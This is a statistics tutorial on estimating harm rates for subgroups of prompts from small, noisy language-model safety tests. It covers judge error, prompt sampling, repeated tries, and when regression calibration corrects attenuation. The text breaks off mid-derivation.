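# Estimating true harm rates for subgroups of prompts from small, noisy safety tests: where regression calibration applies and where it does not

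## Harm rates for subgroups of prompts and the errors in them

Developers and outside testers check the safety of a language model by sending it prompts that invite harmful answers and counting how often it gives one. They usually break the count down by subgroup, meaning a set of test prompts that share a feature, such as a harm category (self-harm or fraud, for example), a language or a type of attack. Developers use the breakdown to decide where to retrain the model or add filters. Yet the rate for a single subgroup is often based on a few dozen prompts and on an automatic grader that makes mistakes.

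Regression calibration is a standard statistical correction for noisy measurements. Noise in a predictor weakens its apparent relation to an outcome, an effect called attenuation. Regression calibration counters this by replacing each noisy value with the expected true value, given the measurement and the other variables. Whether it can recover the true harm rates for subgroups of prompts, or the true gaps between subgroups, depends on which errors the measured rates contain.

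### How a harm rate comes about

A tester writes or collects prompts and sorts them into subgroups. The model responds to each prompt, and a judge, which may be a small classifier, a second language model or a person, labels each response harmful or harmless. The tester then calculates the flagged rate for each subgroup, which is the share of its responses that the judge labeled harmful. Each of these steps can make the flagged rate differ from the true harm rate.

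One source of error is the choice of prompts. People could ask for help with fraud in countless ways, and a test contains perhaps 25 of them. A different 25 would include more or fewer of the phrasings that the model handles badly. If the tester drew the prompts at random from a large pool, the resulting error is sampling noise, the random gap between the rate in a finite sample and the rate it estimates. This error shrinks as the sample grows. But testers rarely draw prompts at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, describes test sets that OpenAI built around cases its existing models were getting wrong, and warns that error rates on them do not represent average production traffic. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not bring the measured rate closer to the rate in ordinary use.

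The response is also a random draw, because language models normally generate text with some randomness. A prompt that gets a refusal now may get harmful instructions on the next attempt. With one response per prompt, the tester sees one outcome for each prompt but not the probability of that outcome.

The judge is another source of error. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Suppose 20 of 200 responses are harmful and the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful responses and 18 of the 180 harmless ones, so the flagged rate is 18% when the true rate is 10%. Testing 2,000 responses instead of 200 would still give about 18%. When harm is rare, false alarms (harmless responses flagged) can outnumber misses (harmful responses passed) because there are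 so many more harmless responses. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports that its evaluator's false alarms are much more likely than its misses.

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity requires gold labels, which are labels that testers are prepared to treat as the truth. These usually come from careful human review, which is slow and expensive, so testers tend to have few or none. Sensitivity and specificity may also vary between subgroups, since a judge may be worse in some languages or on some topics than on others.

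The last error comes from assigning prompts to subgroups. A tester sets a prompt's language and attack type, but has to judge its harm category. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a study of jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy for one of the ten prompts under "Political Activities", while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. The "Adult Content" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. There is nothing wrong with a helpful answer to that request, but Chu and colleagues counted it as a successful attack. They reported success rates of 80% to 94% without any jailbreak for some categories, including Adult Content.

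Misfiling prompts from one harmful category under another pulls the second category's apparent harm rate toward the first's. If a fifth of the prompts filed under a category with a true rate of 50% really belong to one with a rate of 4%, the category's apparent rate falls to about 41%. A larger test doesn't correct this error if the same share of prompts is misfiled.

### Which rate is the true one

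*AILuminate* names the selection of prompts, the imperfect evaluator and the randomness of responses as prominent reasons for its uncertainty about the true harm rate. That rate has no meaning until the tester has fixed a criterion of harm, a set or population of prompts, and a number of tries.

The criterion for harm is not fixed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has annotators score each response on two scales, "Legitimization" and "Enablement", and a separate document specifies which scores count as a violation, so MLCommons can revise the threshold without changing the scoring rubric. A stricter threshold would raise a model's harm rate even if its responses stayed the same, and the new rate would be as true as the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criterion applied without error, *s*, from the judge that stands in for it, *J*. The tester wants to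 know *s* but sees only *J*. A criterion can be exact and still useless, and their example is whether the response contains the word "hibiscus".

The grading rubric matters more when comparing subgroups than when estimating a single rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers several kinds of long conversation in which a simulated user gradually moves towards a harmful goal. Anthropic uses a separate rubric for each risk area and warns against comparing scores across areas. In its tests on influence operations, for instance, partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful. A gap between two areas could therefore reflect differences in the rubrics as much as the model's behaviour, and no statistical correction will fix that.

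The next choice is whether to estimate the harm rate for the prompts in the test or for the wider set of prompts they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. The report discusses right and wrong answers, but the distinction applies directly to harm.

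A little algebra helps here. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a response to prompt $i$ gets a flag. Write $\bar p$ for the average of these chances over the subgroup, $V$ for their variance from prompt to prompt, and $W$ for the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is for a given prompt. The two parts always add up to $V + W = \bar p(1-\bar p)$. With $n$ randomly drawn prompts and $m$ responses to each, the variance of the flagged rate is

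$$\frac{V}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}$$

as an estimate for the wider population of prompts, and only $W/(nm)$ as an estimate for the fixed set. Extra responses to the same prompts wear down $W$ and leave $V$ where it was. Only extra prompts reduce both.

If a model always gives harmful answers to a fifth of the prompts in a subgroup and never to the rest, one response per prompt gives the fixed-set rate exactly, but the population rate is as uncertain as if each result had been a biased coin toss. Real models fall somewhere between this full consistency and a coin toss on every prompt, and where they fall varies by task. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. On one, about reading small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question and varied more between questions. On the other, about formal logic,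 the pattern was the reverse. NIST also notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the population it represents.

Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests ran 61 prompts ten times each, and Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling noise) depends on how much the chance of a refusal varies between prompts, which can't be determined from the overall rate. If every prompt had the same chance of a refusal, the 610 runs would count as 610 independent observations and the standard error would be 1.2 percentage points. If each prompt always produced the same outcome, the runs would count as only 61 observations, and the standard error for the population rate would be 3.8 points.

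The harm rate also depends on the number of tries. An attacker who can ask again needs only one success, and if a prompt has chance $p$ of a harmful response, the chance of at least one in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, which rises quickly with $K$. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the 31% came from a single response. At 392 tries, a prompt with a 1% chance of harm per response yields at least one harmful response 98% of the time, so the comparison gives very little evidence of which method is better.

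They also reran the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues, without any jailbreak, on the older open model Llama 2 7B Chat. The original study had reported a one-try rate of 31%. With 50 tries per prompt, at a setting that makes responses more random, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. (The judge was a different one, so part of the difference may lie there.)

Converting a subgroup's one-try harm rate into its many-try rate requires knowing how the risk is spread over the prompts. If every prompt in a subgroup has a 20% chance of harm on each try, ten tries raise the subgroup's rate to 89%. If a fifth of the prompts always produce harm and the others never do, the rate stays at 20% however many tries the attacker makes. False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge with 99% specificity that reads 50 harmless responses to one prompt has about a 40% chance of flagging at least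 one of them, if its mistakes are independent. Many-try measures are still used, with good reason, because real attackers retry. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI gives the attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every one.

From here on, "true harm rate" means the probability that a single response to a prompt from the subgroup's wider population is harmful by the stated criterion, when that criterion is applied without error.

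### How small the subgroups are

Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts cover 16 categories, with ten prompts in each. In a subgroup of ten, one response changes the harm rate by ten percentage points.

Current reports from large developers generally use bigger test sets. Anthropic's card reports a harmless rate of 99.67% on 300 harmful prompts about elections, which means one failure. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the 112 malicious computer-use tasks, which cover three risk areas with an average of about 37 tasks each. The influence-operations suite has 16 scenarios, with ten conversations generated from each. As with the coding prompts, these 160 conversations may carry much less information than 160 separate scenarios would. For long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reports an appropriate response rate of 60%, plus or minus 14 points, with no count beside it. If that margin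 is a conventional 95% interval, about 47 independent conversations would produce it.

For $n$ independent prompts with one response each, the standard error of a rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In percentage points:

| Rate | 10 prompts | 25 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 12.6 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 15.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. A gap between two subgroups is noisier than either rate because it contains the noise of both. If each subgroup has 25 prompts and a harm rate of 20%, the standard error of the gap is 11.3 points, so an observed gap of 20 points between two subgroups chosen in advance could plausibly be due to chance.

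The formula also fails for subgroups with no flags, which is where safety testers would most like to use it. It gives an estimated rate of zero with an estimated standard error of zero, as if the rate were known exactly. But if a subgroup's true flag rate were 26%, about one in twenty tests of ten responses would still produce no flags. For 25 clean responses the corresponding rate is 11%, and for 100 it is 3%.

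### A running example

An example test has eight subgroups, A to H, of 25 prompts each. The model gives one response per prompt, and one automatic judge labels all 200 responses by a single criterion.

| Subgroup | Flagged, of 25 | Flagged rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4% | 3.9 |
| B | 2 | 8% | 5.4 |
| C | 3 | 12% | 6.5 |
| D | 3 | 12% | 6.5 |
| E | 5 | 20% | 8.0 |
| F | 6 | 24% | 8.5 |
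| G | 8 | 32% | 9.3 |
| H | 12 | 48% | 10.0 |

The judge flagged 40 responses, so the mean flagged rate is 20%. H and A, the highest and lowest of the eight subgroups, differ by 44 points, with a standard error of 10.7. That difference would be well beyond chance for two subgroups picked beforehand, but these two were picked for their extreme rates. If all eight subgroups had the same 20% chance of a flag, sampling noise alone would separate the highest and lowest by about 23 points on average. The subgroups therefore very probably do differ in how often the judge flags them, but the raw gap is not enough to tell by how much.

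The table does not show how often the model did harm. Without gold labels, we cannot tell which of the 40 flagged responses were harmful and which were false alarms. A judge with 95% specificity would flag, on average, 1.25 of every 25 harmless responses, so the one flag in subgroup A could be a false alarm.

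## Attenuation and how regression calibration corrects it

Developers often measure flagged rates to predict harm in deployment. They want to know whether subgroups with higher flagged rates in testing also produce more harmful incidents once the public is using the model, and how many more to expect for each extra percentage point. Suppose the developer in the running example has deployment records that give, for each of the eight subgroups, the number of harmful incidents that human reviewers confirmed per 10,000 conversations.

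| Subgroup | Flagged rate in the test | Incidents per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8 |
| B | 8% | 3 |
| C | 12% | 14 |
| D | 12% | 6 |
| E | 20% | 16 |
| F | 24% | 9 |
| G | 32% | 19 |
| H | 48% | 21 |

A least-squares line through these eight points has a slope of 0.36, so each extra percentage point in the flagged rate goes with 0.36 more incidents per 10,000 conversations. A one-point difference in the true flagged rate probably goes with a larger increase than that, because sampling noise in the measured rates attenuates the slope.

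### Why noise in a predictor flattens the slope

Write $X$ for the rate at which the judge would flag responses if the tester could run a subgroup's whole population of prompts, $W$ for the flagged rate in the test, and $Y$ for the incident rate. ($X$ still contains the judge's own mistakes, which are not classical error and need a different correction.) The developer would like to know $\beta$ in

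$$Y = \alpha + \beta X + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects the incident rate. The test supplies only $W = X + U$. The derivation needs $U$ to be classical error, meaning that it averages zero at every value of $X$, and to have no connection with $\varepsilon$. Sampling noise from randomly drawn prompts does average zero.

With enough subgroups, the least-squares slope of $Y$ on $W$ settles at $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W)/\mathrm{Var}(W)$, where the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}$ measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The numerator is

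$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W) = \mathrm{Cov}(\alpha + \beta X + \varepsilon,\; X + U) = \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(X),$$

because $U$ is unrelated to both $X$ and $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to $X$. The noise adds nothing here. It does add to the denominator, since $\mathrm{Var}(W) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(U)$. So the slope on the noisy predictor is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\beta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(U)}.$$

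The factor $\lambda$ is the reliability, the share of the variance in the observed rates that comes from variance in the true rates. It lies between 0 and 1, so the slope estimated from the observed rates is always closer to zero than the true slope.

In the table, subgroup H has the highest flagged rate of the eight, probably in part because of an unlucky draw of prompts. Its incident rate depends on $X$, which is likely below 48%. On a graph, H is therefore too far to the right for its height, and A is probably too far to the left. Noise spreads the points horizontally but not vertically, so the line through them is flatter.

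Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in notes for a course on measurement error, demonstrate attenuation with 50 simulated points. The true slope is 1 and the noise has the same variance as $X$, so the reliability is one half and the fitted slope tends towards 0.5. Adding more points with the same noise would not remove this bias. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, makes the same point about correlations. In the safety example, adding more subgroups of 25 prompts would give a more precise estimate of the attenuated slope. Adding prompts to each subgroup would reduce $\mathrm{Var}(U)$ and bring the slope closer to $\beta$.

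Unlike noise in the predictor, noise in the outcome leaves the estimated slope correct on average. Chance variation in a subgroup's incident count becomes part of $\varepsilon$ and makes the slope less certain.

In textbook versions of classical error, every unit also has the same error variance. Flagged rates have unequal error variances. In the running example, their standard errors go from 3.9 points for A to 10.0 for H, outside the two-to-one range that Carroll and Ruppert treat as tolerable. The slope formula still holds because it uses only the average error variance. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, add that treating uneven error as classical may still give a good correction in many circumstances.

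### Dividing by the reliability

If the slope on the noisy predictor is $\lambda\beta$, dividing it by the reliability $\lambda$ recovers $\beta$. With a reliability of 0.72 for the eight flagged rates, which can be estimated from the test data, the corrected slope is 0.36/0.72 = 0.50 incidents per 10,000 conversations for each percentage point.

The idea goes back to "The proof and measurement of association between two things", published in 1904 by the psychologist Charles Spearman. *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014) describes how the paper split an observed score into a true score and an error, and used parallel tests to measure reliability. Noise in either variable weakens a correlation, so Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Correcting a regression slope requires only the predictor's reliability. In a companion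 paper of the same year, Spearman argued that simple mental tests correlated weakly with school performance more because of poor measurement than because the underlying relation was weak. Revelle notes that the samples were very small.

Dividing by $\lambda$ removes the bias but does not reduce the uncertainty. The slope of 0.36 has a standard error of 0.11, which the correction increases to 0.15. If $\lambda$ is known exactly, a 95% interval for the corrected slope still runs from about 0.13 to 0.86. The test of whether the slope is zero is valid without correction, because $\lambda\beta$ is zero exactly when $\beta$ is, but noise in the measured rates makes the test less likely to detect a real relation. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error*, a primer for nutrition researchers, this noise multiplies the effective sample size by roughly $\lambda$. By that estimate,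 the eight subgroups provide less information than six with exactly known rates would.

Whether to correct the slope depends on its use. A developer who tests a ninth subgroup with 25 prompts and wants to predict its incident rate should use the uncorrected slope, 0.36, because the new flagged rate will be as noisy as the old ones. But if retraining lowers a subgroup's $X$ by ten points and incidents fall as the relationship between the two predicts, the best estimate is five fewer incidents per 10,000 conversations, compared with 3.6 fewer under the uncorrected slope.

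### Regression calibration step by step

Regression calibration reaches the same answer by changing the predictor instead of the slope, which lets it handle other variables and other kinds of outcome model. Carroll and Ruppert credit the general method to two papers from 1990, one by Gleser and one by Carroll and Stefanski. With $Z$ for the other variables in the regression, it goes like this:

1. Using data that contain $X$ or an acceptable substitute for it, fit a model for $E[X \mid W, Z]$, the expected true value given $W$ and $Z$.
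2. For every unit in the main data, calculate the prediction $\hat X$ from this model.
3. Fit the outcome model with $\hat X$ in the place of $W$.
4. Calculate standard errors that allow for the uncertainty in the calibration model as well as the outcome model.

*Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) describes the procedure as a form of imputation, in which the analyst treats $X$ as missing and fills each gap with its conditional mean. The reason this works in a linear model takes one line:

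$$E[Y \mid W, Z] = E\{E[Y \mid X, Z] \mid W, Z\} = \alpha + \beta\,E[X \mid W, Z] + \gamma Z.$$

So the regression of $Y$ on $\hat X$ and $Z$ has the right slope, $\beta$.

When $W$ is the only predictor, the calibration model is a straight line, $\hat X = \mu + \lambda(W - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean rate. With $\mu$ = 20% and $\lambda$ = 0.72, H's 48% becomes 40.2% and A's 4% becomes 8.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 44 points to 31.7, but the difference in fitted incidents stays at 15.8, so the slope rises from 0.36 to 0.50. Substituting the prediction therefore gives the same slope as dividing by $\lambda$. *Linear mixed models for replication data* (Bartlett, De Stavola and Frost, 2009) confirms that the two estimates are identical when every unit has the same number of repeated measurements and both methods use the same variance estimates. Subgroups of unequal size have unequal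 reliabilities, so a single $\lambda$ is not enough for them. In the linear case, neither $X$ nor the noise has to follow a normal distribution.

The first equality in the derivation assumes that $W$ gives no further information about $Y$ once $X$ and $Z$ are known, which statisticians call non-differential error. A developer could easily violate this assumption. If the company were alarmed by H's measured rate of 48% and filtered that kind of request, the incident rate would fall because of the measured rate, whatever the true rate was. A tester would also violate the assumption by building the test from prompts that caused the incidents.

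Using the same automatic judge for both the test and the deployment incidents would cause a related problem, since a topic on which it tends to raise false alarms would score high on both. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists a similar exception to the rule that measurement error usually pulls estimates towards zero, which arises when people report exposures and illnesses on the same questionnaire. In the running example, human reviewers confirmed the incidents, so the two measures at least do not share a judge. Carroll and Ruppert point out that it is impossible to test whether error is non-differential without validation data. The developer has to justify that assumption from how the data were produced.

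### Why the other variables belong in the calibration model

Calibrating $W$ on its own and adding the other variables afterwards gives wrong answers. Suppose half the subgroups contain English prompts and half contain prompts in other languages, and $Z$ records which. The true flagged rate is 15 points higher on average in the other languages, and language has no further effect on incidents. The correct regression would therefore have a slope of 0.50 on $X$ and a coefficient of zero on language.

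Within each language the true rates vary less than they do overall, while the noise is as large as before. The relevant reliability is now

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X \mid Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(X \mid Z) + \mathrm{Var}(U)},$$

which comes to 0.62 with the example's variances. Regressing incidents on the raw flagged rate and language would give a slope of 0.31. It would also give language a coefficient of 2.9 incidents per 10,000 conversations, by the formula $(1-\lambda_1)\beta\gamma_Z$ that Carroll and Ruppert derive, with $\gamma_Z$ for the 15-point difference. The developer would conclude that non-English conversations are more dangerous than their test results suggest. In fact the noisy flagged rate has failed to account for the whole difference in $X$, and the language variable has picked up the remainder.

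Calibration without $Z$ only rescales $W$, so it would raise the slope from 0.31 to 0.43 but leave the spurious language effect at 2.9. If the calibration model includes $Z$, its predictions move each flagged rate towards the mean for its own language, which raises the slope to 0.50 and removes the language effect.

The National Cancer Institute gives rules for which other variables the calibration model may include. A variable may be included if it helps to predict $X$ but has no connection with $Y$ once $X$ and $Z$ are known, because it makes the prediction more precise. Another team's independent test of the same subgroups might qualify. A variable that affects incidents other than through $X$, such as the presence of a filter, must be left out unless the outcome model also includes it.

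### Standard errors

Software that fits the outcome model treats $\hat X$ as data, although the calibration model is itself an estimate, so the reported standard errors are too small. In *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022), Boe, Shaw and colleagues give an example on potassium intake where the reported standard error was 0.59 and the correct one was 0.66. The 95% interval for the odds ratio changed from 0.61–0.94 to 0.60–0.96. The change is modest, but their calibration model came from a sizeable health study.

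The usual remedy is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a sample of units with replacement, refits the calibration model and the outcome model, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting slopes estimates the standard error. Boe and colleagues generally recommend at least 1,000 rounds. If only some units have gold values, they advise drawing separately from the units with and without them, so that every round has the same number of each.

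For a single predictor there is also an approximate formula, which Keogh and White call the delta method. If the estimates of $\lambda$ and of the uncorrected slope are roughly independent, it reads

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta^*)}{\hat\lambda^2} + \frac{\hat\beta^{*2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda)}{\hat\lambda^4}.$$

If the reliability of 0.72 had a standard error of 0.15, the standard error of the corrected slope would rise from 0.15 to 0.18. Eight subgroups are also very few for a bootstrap, so some rounds will produce a reliability close to zero, and dividing by it gives absurd slopes.

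When reliability is low, regression calibration greatly magnifies any error already in the estimate. Carroll and Ruppert work through a study of saturated fat and breast cancer in which over 75% of the variance in measured fat intake, given the other variables, appeared to be noise. The uncorrected coefficient was −0.97, which would mean that fat protects against cancer. This figure depended heavily on the three people with the highest measured intake, none of whom had cancer. Changing those three to cases would have moved it to −0.53. The correction multiplied the coefficient, along with any error in it, by nearly five, giving −4.67 with a bootstrap interval from −10.37 to −1.38.

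### Why the method is only approximate in logistic models

Instead of rates per subgroup, the developer might analyse single conversations, each of which either leads to an incident or does not. The standard tool for this is logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of an incident rise linearly with $X$. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve, so the average probability over several values of $X$ differs from the probability at the average $X$. If two equally likely values of $X$ imply log-odds of 0 and 4, the probabilities are 50% and 98%, with a mean of 74%. Regression calibration plugs in the average $X$, which implies log-odds of 2, so it uses a probability of 88% instead of 74%.

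The error hardly matters in two situations. The first is when outcomes are rare. The curve is then close to an exponential, and averaging an exponential over normally distributed uncertainty of constant size multiplies every probability by the same factor, which changes the intercept but not the slope. *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) attributes this justification to Rosner and colleagues. The second is when $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X \mid W)$ is small, because the curve is then nearly straight over the likely values of $X$ given $W$. The same paper attributes this condition, which does not require rare outcomes, to Kuha.

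Keogh and White describe a refinement that shows how small is small enough. It implies

$$\beta^* \approx \frac{\lambda\beta}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X \mid W)}}.$$

If $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X \mid W)$ equals 1, dividing by $\lambda$ alone leaves the slope about 14% too low. In the running example, the remaining uncertainty about a subgroup's $X$ has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the odds of an incident doubled with every ten points of $X$, the slope would be about 3% too low, which is negligible compared with the sampling error. Incidents are also rare, so the logistic approximation adds little error here.

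Curved relations between predictor and outcome are harder to correct, because classical error makes them look straighter than they are. Statisticians are still comparing the available corrections. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a blinded simulation study to compare them.

### Where the calibration data come from

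The first step of the algorithm needs data that link $W$ to $X$. The best source is gold values of $X$ for a subset of the units, because the analyst can then regress $X$ on $W$ and $Z$ directly, without assuming that the error is classical. The subset should be random, as Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) assume in *mecor*, which describes software for these corrections. For a safety test, a gold value is a subgroup's rate measured on enough prompts to make the noise negligible. At a rate of 20%, 2,500 prompts reduce the standard error to 0.8 points. If the gold values used human labels instead of the judge's, the same regression would give the expected true harm rate and so account for the judge's errors too. This approach is difficult when there are few subgroups, because gold values for three out of eight would give the regression only three points.

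A noisy reference can replace gold values if it is right on average for each unit and its errors are independent of those in $W$. For example, human reviewers could label responses to 25 new prompts per subgroup, and the analyst would regress the human rates on the flagged rates. The prompts must be new because, if the reviewers relabeled responses from the original test, an unlucky draw of prompts would raise both rates together, and the analyst would mistake this shared noise for a real difference.

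Repeated measurements are cheaper, since they need no better instrument. The tester measures each subgroup again in the same way and regresses the second rate $W_2$ on the first, $W_1$, together with $Z$. Keogh and White's toolkit is built around this method. With a single predictor the slope of that regression is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_1, W_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(W_1)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(U)} = \lambda,$$

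because the independent errors drop out of the covariance. It works well in large samples. Bartlett and colleagues simulated studies of 5,000 people, only 500 of whom had a second measurement, with reliabilities as low as one third. They found little bias in the corrected linear slopes.

But repeats are enough only if the error is classical. Any error that recurs in both measurements looks like part of $X$. Keogh and White write the more general case as

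$$W_j = \psi + \theta X + U_j,$$

where $\psi$ is a constant shift, $\theta$ stretches or compresses the true differences, and the errors $U_1$ and $U_2$ may have a correlation $\rho$. No number of repeats can estimate $\psi$, $\theta$ or $\rho$. An automatic judge that misses a tenth of all harmful responses will miss a tenth of them next time as well.

Running the same 25 prompts again captures the randomness of the responses but not the error from sampling those particular prompts, so the two rates will agree too closely and the estimate of $\lambda$ will be too high. Fresh prompts solve this if they are a new random draw. If the same person writes both sets from the same few templates, the two sets still share some error.

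Keogh and White's answer is to try plausible values for the unknown quantities. Under their model, if the second rate regressed on the first has slope $\lambda^*$, the correct divisor is

$$\lambda = \frac{\lambda^* - \rho}{\theta(1-\rho)}.$$

Suppose two rounds of testing gave an estimated reliability of 0.72, but their errors had a correlation of 0.2 because the rounds shared templates. With $\theta$ = 1, the divisor would be 0.65 instead of 0.72, and the corrected slope would be 0.55 instead of 0.50.

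The remaining option is to take the calibration from an outside study, which requires the relation between $W$ and $X$ to be the same in both studies. Carroll and Ruppert call borrowing $\lambda$ a "bad idea" because $\lambda$ depends on how much the true values vary as well as on the noise. They compare a group of Boston-area nurses with a national sample who filled in the same diet questionnaire. The variance of the differences between repeated answers was 47 for the nurses and 45 for the national sample, so the questionnaire was about equally noisy in both groups. The variance of the sums, however, was 152 for the nurses and 296 for the national sample. With two answers per person, those figures give reliabilities of about 0.53 and 0.74 for a single answer. Correcting the national results with the nurses' reliability would therefore overstate the slope by nearly 40%.

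The same problem arises when a developer reuses a reliability from an earlier model. If retraining halved every true flagged rate in the running example, the variance of the true rates would fall by 75%, but the sampling variance would fall by only about 40%. The reliability would therefore drop from 0.72 to about 0.52 on an identical test. The error variance usually carries over to new data better than the reliability does, and the analyst can combine it with the variance of $W$ in the new data to recalculate the reliability.

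### Berkson error

Some errors do not flatten a linear slope at all. Suppose the developer wants to predict incidents for 200 products that customers have built on the model, and has no test results for the individual products. Each product gets the rate of the harm category it mostly deals with. The products' own rates scatter around the category's rate, so now the true value is the assigned value plus an error:

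$$X = W + e,$$

with $e$ averaging zero at every value of $W$. Statisticians call this Berkson error. In classical error the measurement scatters around the truth, and here the truth scatters around the measurement. The covariance of $Y$ and $W$ is then $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$, provided that $W$ is also unrelated to $\varepsilon$, and dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(W)$ gives $\beta$. The points lie further from the line, but its slope is right on average.

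Correcting for attenuation in this case would change a correct 0.36 to an incorrect 0.50. The National Cancer Institute cites this mistake, treating Berkson error as classical, as an example of a correction that can leave an estimate more biased than no correction. Real data often contain both types of error. If the category rates came from 25 prompts each, they would also contain classical error, and the developer would need to correct for that part alone.

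Regression calibration works by turning classical error into Berkson error. The true rate then differs from the prediction $\hat X$ by an error that averages zero at every predicted value, so the error no longer flattens the outcome regression. Individual predictions may still be far from the true rate. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that knowing the distribution of the noise is enough to estimate the relation between $X$ and $Y$, but not to recreate the individual values of $X$. The National Cancer Institute accordingly warns against using the predictions to describe how true values are distributed or to sort units into groups.

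## Which subgroup comparisons are attenuated

When a developer uses flagged rates to predict incidents, the noisy rate is the predictor. Testers more often ask how much two subgroups differ, whether two models have the same weak spots, or whether hard prompts produce more harm than easy ones. Noise affects each of these comparisons differently, and dividing by the reliability λ helps with only one.

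### The gap between two rates

Suppose a tester decides before the test to compare subgroups B and G of the running example. Their flagged rates are 8% and 32%, a gap of 24 points. As before, each flagged rate $W$ is the rate $X$ in the whole population of prompts plus sampling noise $U$, which averages zero. Then

$$E[W_G - W_B] = X_G - X_B + E[U_G] - E[U_B] = X_G - X_B,$$
$$\mathrm{Var}(W_G - W_B) = \mathrm{Var}(U_G) + \mathrm{Var}(U_B).$$

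The first line implies that the measured gap is right on average, however few prompts there are. The second gives a standard error of 10.8 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 3 to 45 points. More prompts would narrow the interval but would not, on average, move its centre.

The reliability doesn't appear in these lines because the flagged rate is now the outcome. The predictor is the prompt's subgroup, which the tester is assumed to know exactly. Dividing the 24-point gap by 0.72 would increase it to 33 points, and a tester who did this routinely would overstate gaps by 39% on average.

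Replacing each rate with its calibrated prediction causes the opposite mistake. In the earlier language example, a calibration model that ignores language would shrink the 15-point gap to 10.8. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, warn that replacing a noisy continuous outcome with a predicted value is generally a poor strategy for this reason. A calibration model that includes language would preserve the 15-point gap on average, as the raw rates already do.

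The proof requires the noise to average zero in both subgroups. Shaw, He and Shepherd (2018), in *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure*, point out that outcome error related to the other variables biases the coefficients of a linear regression. A judge that raises more false alarms in one language than in another produces this kind of error, as does a tester who writes trickier prompts in one language.

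Ratios of rates are less stable than differences. The judge flagged H twelve times as often as A, but A had only one flag. A second flag would have halved the ratio, and with no flags it would have been infinite. If A's true flag rate is 4%, about 36% of tests with 25 prompts would produce no flags.

Measures of spread across many subgroups come out too large. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows this for the measures fairness researchers use to summarize how a classifier's performance differs between groups, such as the average distance from the mean and the difference between the best and worst group. The problem occurs even when each group's estimated rate is right on average, because errors in either direction tend to push the groups apart. For the variance, the excess is exactly the average sampling variance of the rates. In the running example, removing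 it lowers the standard deviation between subgroups from 14.5 points to 12.3.

A simple bootstrap does not fix this, because each resample adds more noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract one allowance for the original noise and another for the noise from resampling. After they applied this correction to a standard income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did. The 44-point difference between H and A, the highest and lowest subgroups, is subject to the same exaggeration.

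### The correlation between two sets of rates

A developer may want to know whether a new model is weak in the same areas as the old one, and so correlate the two models' flagged rates across the eight subgroups. Both sets of rates are noisy. If their errors are independent, the noise drops out of the covariance but inflates both variances, and the observed correlation is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(W_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(W_2)}} = r\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2},$$

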